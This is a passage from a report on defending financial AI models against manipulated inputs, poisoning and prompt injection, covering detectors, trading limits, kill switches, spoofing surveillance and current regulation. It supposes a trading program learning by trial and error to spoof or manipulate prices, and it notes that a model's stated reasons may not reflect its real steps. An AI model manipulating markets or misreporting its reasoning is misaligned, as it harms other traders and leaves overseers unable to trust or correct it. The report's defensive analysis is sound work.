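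Protecting a model can reduce its accuracy, as the linear credit model with a pass mark of 0 shows. An applicant who can shift all three inputs by 0.12 can add 0.3 to the score. If the model's weights stay the same, the lender can block this only by raising the pass mark to just above 0.3. It then also refuses honest applicants who score between 0 and 0.3. If 900 out of 1,000 such applicants would have repaid, the lender turns away 900 good customers.

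Adversarial training can work better than raising the score needed to pass, because it can also make the model rely more on inputs that are hard to falsify. Accuracy often still falls, as it did by about ten points when Nehemya and colleagues retrained their price model. Adversarial training also protects only against the kinds and sizes of change that the developer included in training.

Checking a second source can catch a false input of any size if the attacker doesn't control both sources. A lender can check a stated income this way, and a trading firm with three price feeds can use the middle price. If two honest feeds show \$100.00 and \$100.01 and a corrupt one shows \$103.00, the firm uses \$100.01. The middle price stays between the two honest ones however far the attacker moves the third.

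A firm that compares only two price feeds has to decide how large a difference between them to tolerate. A fast trader might ignore gaps below 0.05% as differences in timing, and would then have missed the smaller changes that Nehemya and colleagues tested. The firm could remove the timing differences by comparing the recorded prices minute by minute afterwards, but the model would already have traded. Both feeds may also get their prices from the same original supplier, in which case paying for the second adds no protection.

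A delay before acting on unconfirmed news gives the victim of a rumour time to deny it. Whether to wait depends on how often such reports are false. If $q$ is the share that are false, $L$ the loss from acting on a false one and $M$ the cost of reacting late to a true one, waiting is better when

$$qL > (1-q)M$$

If acting on a false report costs 1% and reacting late to a true one costs 0.5%, a trader should wait whenever more than a third of such reports are false. Anonymous posts may be false that often, but a news agency's reports are not, so a program using this rule would have acted at once on the 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hijacked account, which reported an explosion at the White House. To catch the hijacking, the program would need another check, such as whether any other outlet was reporting the explosion. A long-term investor can wait for confirmation, because an hour's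 delay costs almost nothing.

The Financial Stability Board also lists AI tools that inspect inputs, including firewalls that check for prompt injection and liveness tests that check for deepfakes. These tools are often models themselves, so an attacker can try to deceive them too.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose one input in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 90% of the malicious inputs but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. Out of a million inputs:

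| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The detector raises about 111 false alarms for each attack it catches. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm and costs \$40 an hour, the bank spends about \$370 for each attack it finds. That is worth spending to protect a \$20,000 loan but not a \$50 card payment.

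Catching more attacks barely changes the ratio of false alarms to detected attacks. A detector that caught 99% of attacks would still raise 101 false alarms for each one it caught. Reducing the share of genuine inputs wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.1% lowers the number to 11, so a bank with too many alarms should usually try to flag fewer genuine inputs before trying to catch more attacks.

A second check on the flagged inputs can help even more. If it has the same error rates as the first detector and their mistakes are unrelated, 81 attacks and 100 genuine inputs remain flagged, or 1.2 false alarms for each attack. But the bank also misses 19 attacks instead of 10. In practice, the mistakes are likely to be related, because a customer's unusual but genuine purchase may look suspicious to both checks.

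### Limiting what a deceived model can do

A position limit caps how much of an asset a program can hold. If a trading firm allows \$5 million in any one share, a false report that makes the program buy at a price 10% too high costs the firm at most about \$500,000. The limit doesn't protect against small, repeated losses. An attacker who took \$2,000 a day from the same firm would reach \$500,000 in 250 trading days without the program exceeding its limit. A strict limit also reduces the profit from correct forecasts, and limits that tighten when markets become volatile can add to the forced selling that hurts funds holding similar positions.

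A price collar rejects any order too far from a reference price. In the Timber Hill example, a trader made NOK 718 by pushing an invented market maker's bid from NOK 49.70 to NOK 50.70. A collar that stopped the program from bidding more than 1% above its opening bid would have kept the bid from rising past NOK 50.10. The trader would have reached that price with four purchases and earned about NOK 97 before trading fees.

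That result depends on the reference price. If the collar had followed the program's latest price, each small purchase would have moved the collar along with the bid. A collar based on a corrupt data feed is also useless. When prices move sharply for a good reason, the collar blocks sensible orders until somebody resets it.

Collars and size limits work best when nobody can bypass them. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell \$58 million of shares but created an order for \$444 billion. Automatic controls blocked \$255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold \$1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the firm nearly £62 million. They found that the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all the alerts in it. A person who sees 111 false alarms for each real one may well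 dismiss warnings unread too.

A kill switch cancels a trading program's open orders and stops it from sending more. The American broker Knight Capital needed one on 1 August 2012, when a faulty software update sent millions of unwanted orders and cost the firm more than \$460 million in about 45 minutes. If the losses built up evenly, stopping the program after five minutes would have saved about \$400 million.

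A switch that shuts down a trading system is of little use against an attack too slow for anyone to notice. Using it also leaves the firm with whatever positions it held at that moment, and the firm may have sold one half of a trade without buying the other. If many market makers stopped at once, everyone else would find it harder to trade. The Financial Stability Board therefore describes switches that reduce a system's autonomy in stages and hand control back to people, as well as switches that shut it down.

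For AI agents that move money, the board suggests requiring human approval or two separate authorisations for payments above a set value. An attacker could keep each payment below that value, so a firm also needs a limit on the daily total. Approval protects the firm only if people check what they approve. The board recommends investigating staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged.

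Exchange circuit breakers protect the whole market. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless it is already late in the afternoon. At 20%, the market closes for the day. Separate price bands apply to individual shares. For most large companies, the bands are set 5% above and below the average price of the last five minutes. The 1% fall after the 2013 tweet would have been far too small to halt trading across the market under these rules.

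Circuit breakers give people time to find out whether news is true, but traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it. China introduced breakers at 5% and 7% in January 2016. They closed the market early on two of the first four trading days. The second closure came within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the breakers that day.

### Finding spoofers and proving intent

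Surveillance software looks for traders who place a large order on one side of the order book and a small one on the other, then cancel the large order after the small one trades. A single case proves little, so the software compares how often a trader cancels large orders when the small order has just traded and when it hasn't. A market maker might cancel 95% of its large orders within a minute in both cases. If another trader cancels 40% when the small order hasn't traded and 99% when it has, the large orders were probably placed to help the small one trade.

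In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader, of spoofing. It was the first criminal conviction under the American spoofing ban, and it rested partly on how rarely his large orders traded. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 0.08% of them had traded, compared with about 36% of his small ones. The programmer who had built his software also testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act like a decoy.

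Prosecutors had less success against Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for Navinder Sarao. In 2019 the judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the remaining charges, and the government dropped the case. It can be hard to show that the person who built a tool shared the intent of the person who used it, even when a person wrote the code.

If a program learned to spoof by trial and error, there may be no instruction to spoof, so investigators have to look for evidence in people's decisions. They could ask whether the firm trained the program in a simulation where false orders were profitable, whether the firm's tests showed spoofing, and whether anyone kept the program running after a warning. A language model's account of its reasons would be weak evidence because, as the Financial Stability Board notes, the steps the model describes may not be the ones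 it used.

American regulators can sometimes act without proving intent. The CFTC has said that reckless trading alone isn't spoofing, but its broader rule against manipulative schemes does cover recklessness. Its rules also require registered firms to supervise their business diligently, so a firm could be liable for ignoring a program's behaviour even if nobody intended it. In the European Union, regulators can look at an order's effect, and exchanges must be able to identify which algorithm produced each order. This makes it much easier to link a trading pattern to one program, although it doesn't show why the program traded that way.

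Surveillance can also miss schemes that cross markets. America's Consolidated Audit Trail combines orders for shares and options from all the exchanges, but doesn't include futures. Someone who places a misleading order for futures to move a share price, or the reverse, will look less suspicious to a supervisor who sees only one of the two markets.

### The rules in force

Most of the rules that apply to these attacks concern errors, technology failures or risky orders in general. The main binding ones are:

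| Rule | What it requires | Names poisoning or adversarial inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule (SEC Rule 15c3-5) | Brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look wrong in price or size | No |
| EU algorithmic-trading rules (under MiFID II) | Firms need price collars, order-size limits, a kill function and tests of their algorithms; exchanges must be able to halt trading | No |
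| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms must manage technology risk, test their defences, oversee suppliers and report major incidents | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems must be accurate, robust and secure | Yes, both |

The trading rules apply whether a person, a fixed program or a learned model chose the order, so they are useful against attacks their drafters never considered. But they don't require the firm to check whether its model was right, so a program that an attack has caused to trade badly can keep losing money while staying within its limits and complying fully with the rules.

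DORA, which has applied since January 2025, covers some attacks on models much better than others. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of a firm's network and information systems. A break-in by a hacker who changes a bank's training records would fit that definition. A false income typed into the bank's form by an applicant probably would not, and neither would a rumour posted for a trading agent to read, because in both cases the systems work as designed.

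The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also address the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs. Credit scoring of individuals and pricing of life and health insurance count as high-risk. The credit-scoring category explicitly exempts fraud detection, and trading isn't on the high-risk list.

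Even lenders don't have to comply until 2 December 2027. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it.

Guidance on model risk offers a partial defence. American bank regulators issued theirs in 2011 and revised it in April 2026. The 2011 text called for people independent of a model's developers to examine its design, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with outcomes. A bank that did this well would catch some poisoning, but the text covered models that are wrong or misused and did not address tampering by outsiders. Such guidance also lacks the force of law, although examiners can still criticise a bank's practices.

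In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has five principles for managing model risk. They cover identifying models, governance, development, independent validation and measures to reduce risk, but none is specifically about attackers. According to Breeden, the principles apply to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI, and the Bank planned to build on them during 2026.

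### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board proposed 12 practices, which it described as a menu and not an international standard. The first four concern the whole organisation: oversight by the board of directors, clear responsibilities, a risk framework that includes AI, and the ability to adapt. The next six cover the life of an AI system: assessing its importance and risk, selecting it, managing its data, understanding its outputs, testing its performance and having people oversee it. The last two cover cyber risk and outside suppliers.

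The draft lists poisoning, evasion (its term for adversarial inputs) and prompt injection as risks, but none of its 12 practices mentions them. Two practices cover them indirectly. Practice 7 is to use accurate and secure training data, and practice 11 is to include AI risks in cyber tests. A bank could follow both without testing whether an outsider can mislead its credit model.

Some existing test scenarios share this weakness. The draft describes one from a British library of scenarios maintained by the industry and the authorities, in which an attacker uses AI to bypass a firm's controls and create staff accounts. The scenario is a good test of a bank's defences against intruders, but it does not involve deceiving the bank's own models. The draft also suggests red-teaming, in which staff or hired specialists try to make a system fail, and refers firms to public catalogues of attacks on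 machine learning.

The final version appeared on 15 October 2026, with stronger recommendations on AI agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The board also dropped its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the new wording, which warns that agents "do not reason like humans", and adds that an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A limit that was safe when the firm approved an agent may therefore need review after an update.

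India's securities regulator, SEBI, proposed in a June 2025 consultation paper that firms test AI models separately from live trading, keep monitoring them after release, put suitably skilled senior managers in charge and tell clients when AI affects them. Uses that don't directly affect clients would face lighter rules. India had already issued rules for private investors' trading algorithms that February. Under those rules, each order must carry an identifier, and anyone who offers an algorithm whose logic the customer can't see must register as a research analyst. The registration requirement would probably apply to anyone selling a language-model agent to the public.

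### Whether new rules would help

Most regulators in Britain and the United States prefer to apply existing rules. The Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good and bad practice on 19 October 2026, and National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) notes that the regulator proposed no new rules. Campbell's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI.

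GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial-market firms, asked the Financial Stability Board not to let its practices and case studies become prescriptive rules. That concern has some basis, since in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden expects the voluntary practices to influence how supervisors work. GFMA also welcomed the point that avoiding AI carries its own risks. A bank that gave up machine learning to escape adversarial inputs might well lose more to ordinary fraud.

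Detailed rules can also fail before they take effect. In 2015 the CFTC proposed rules for automated trading that would have given it access to firms' source code. It withdrew them in 2020 after strong opposition and adopted broad principles for exchanges instead. Source code would have revealed little about a learned model anyway, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on its trained parameters.

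Parliament's Treasury Committee accused British authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach and called for stress tests specific to AI. Breeden rejected the charge in April, pointing to the Bank's scenario analysis and its work to include AI in cyber and operational tests. The Bank has done a great deal of research and consultation, but none of it obliges a lender to check whether its model can be fooled, and that gap is part of the case for new rules. The Financial Conduct Authority also found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, which left staff with no clear way to raise problems.

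Oversight of suppliers is another gap. The Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would let regulators oversee their services directly. At the time of Breeden's letter, the government had designated none. A regulator acting for every bank might be able to make a large AI company reveal how it protects its training data, which a single bank can't easily do.

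Firms already have good reason to stop attacks that cost them money, so requiring them to use a particular defence would add little, and the requirement could soon be out of date. They have much less reason to prevent losses that fall on others, such as when many funds sell the same assets or a trading program learns to manipulate a price. New rules are easier to justify in those cases. A modest change to incident reports is also easier to justify. If the reports recorded whether and how an offender had deceived a model, supervisors could begin to judge which defences are worth requiring.
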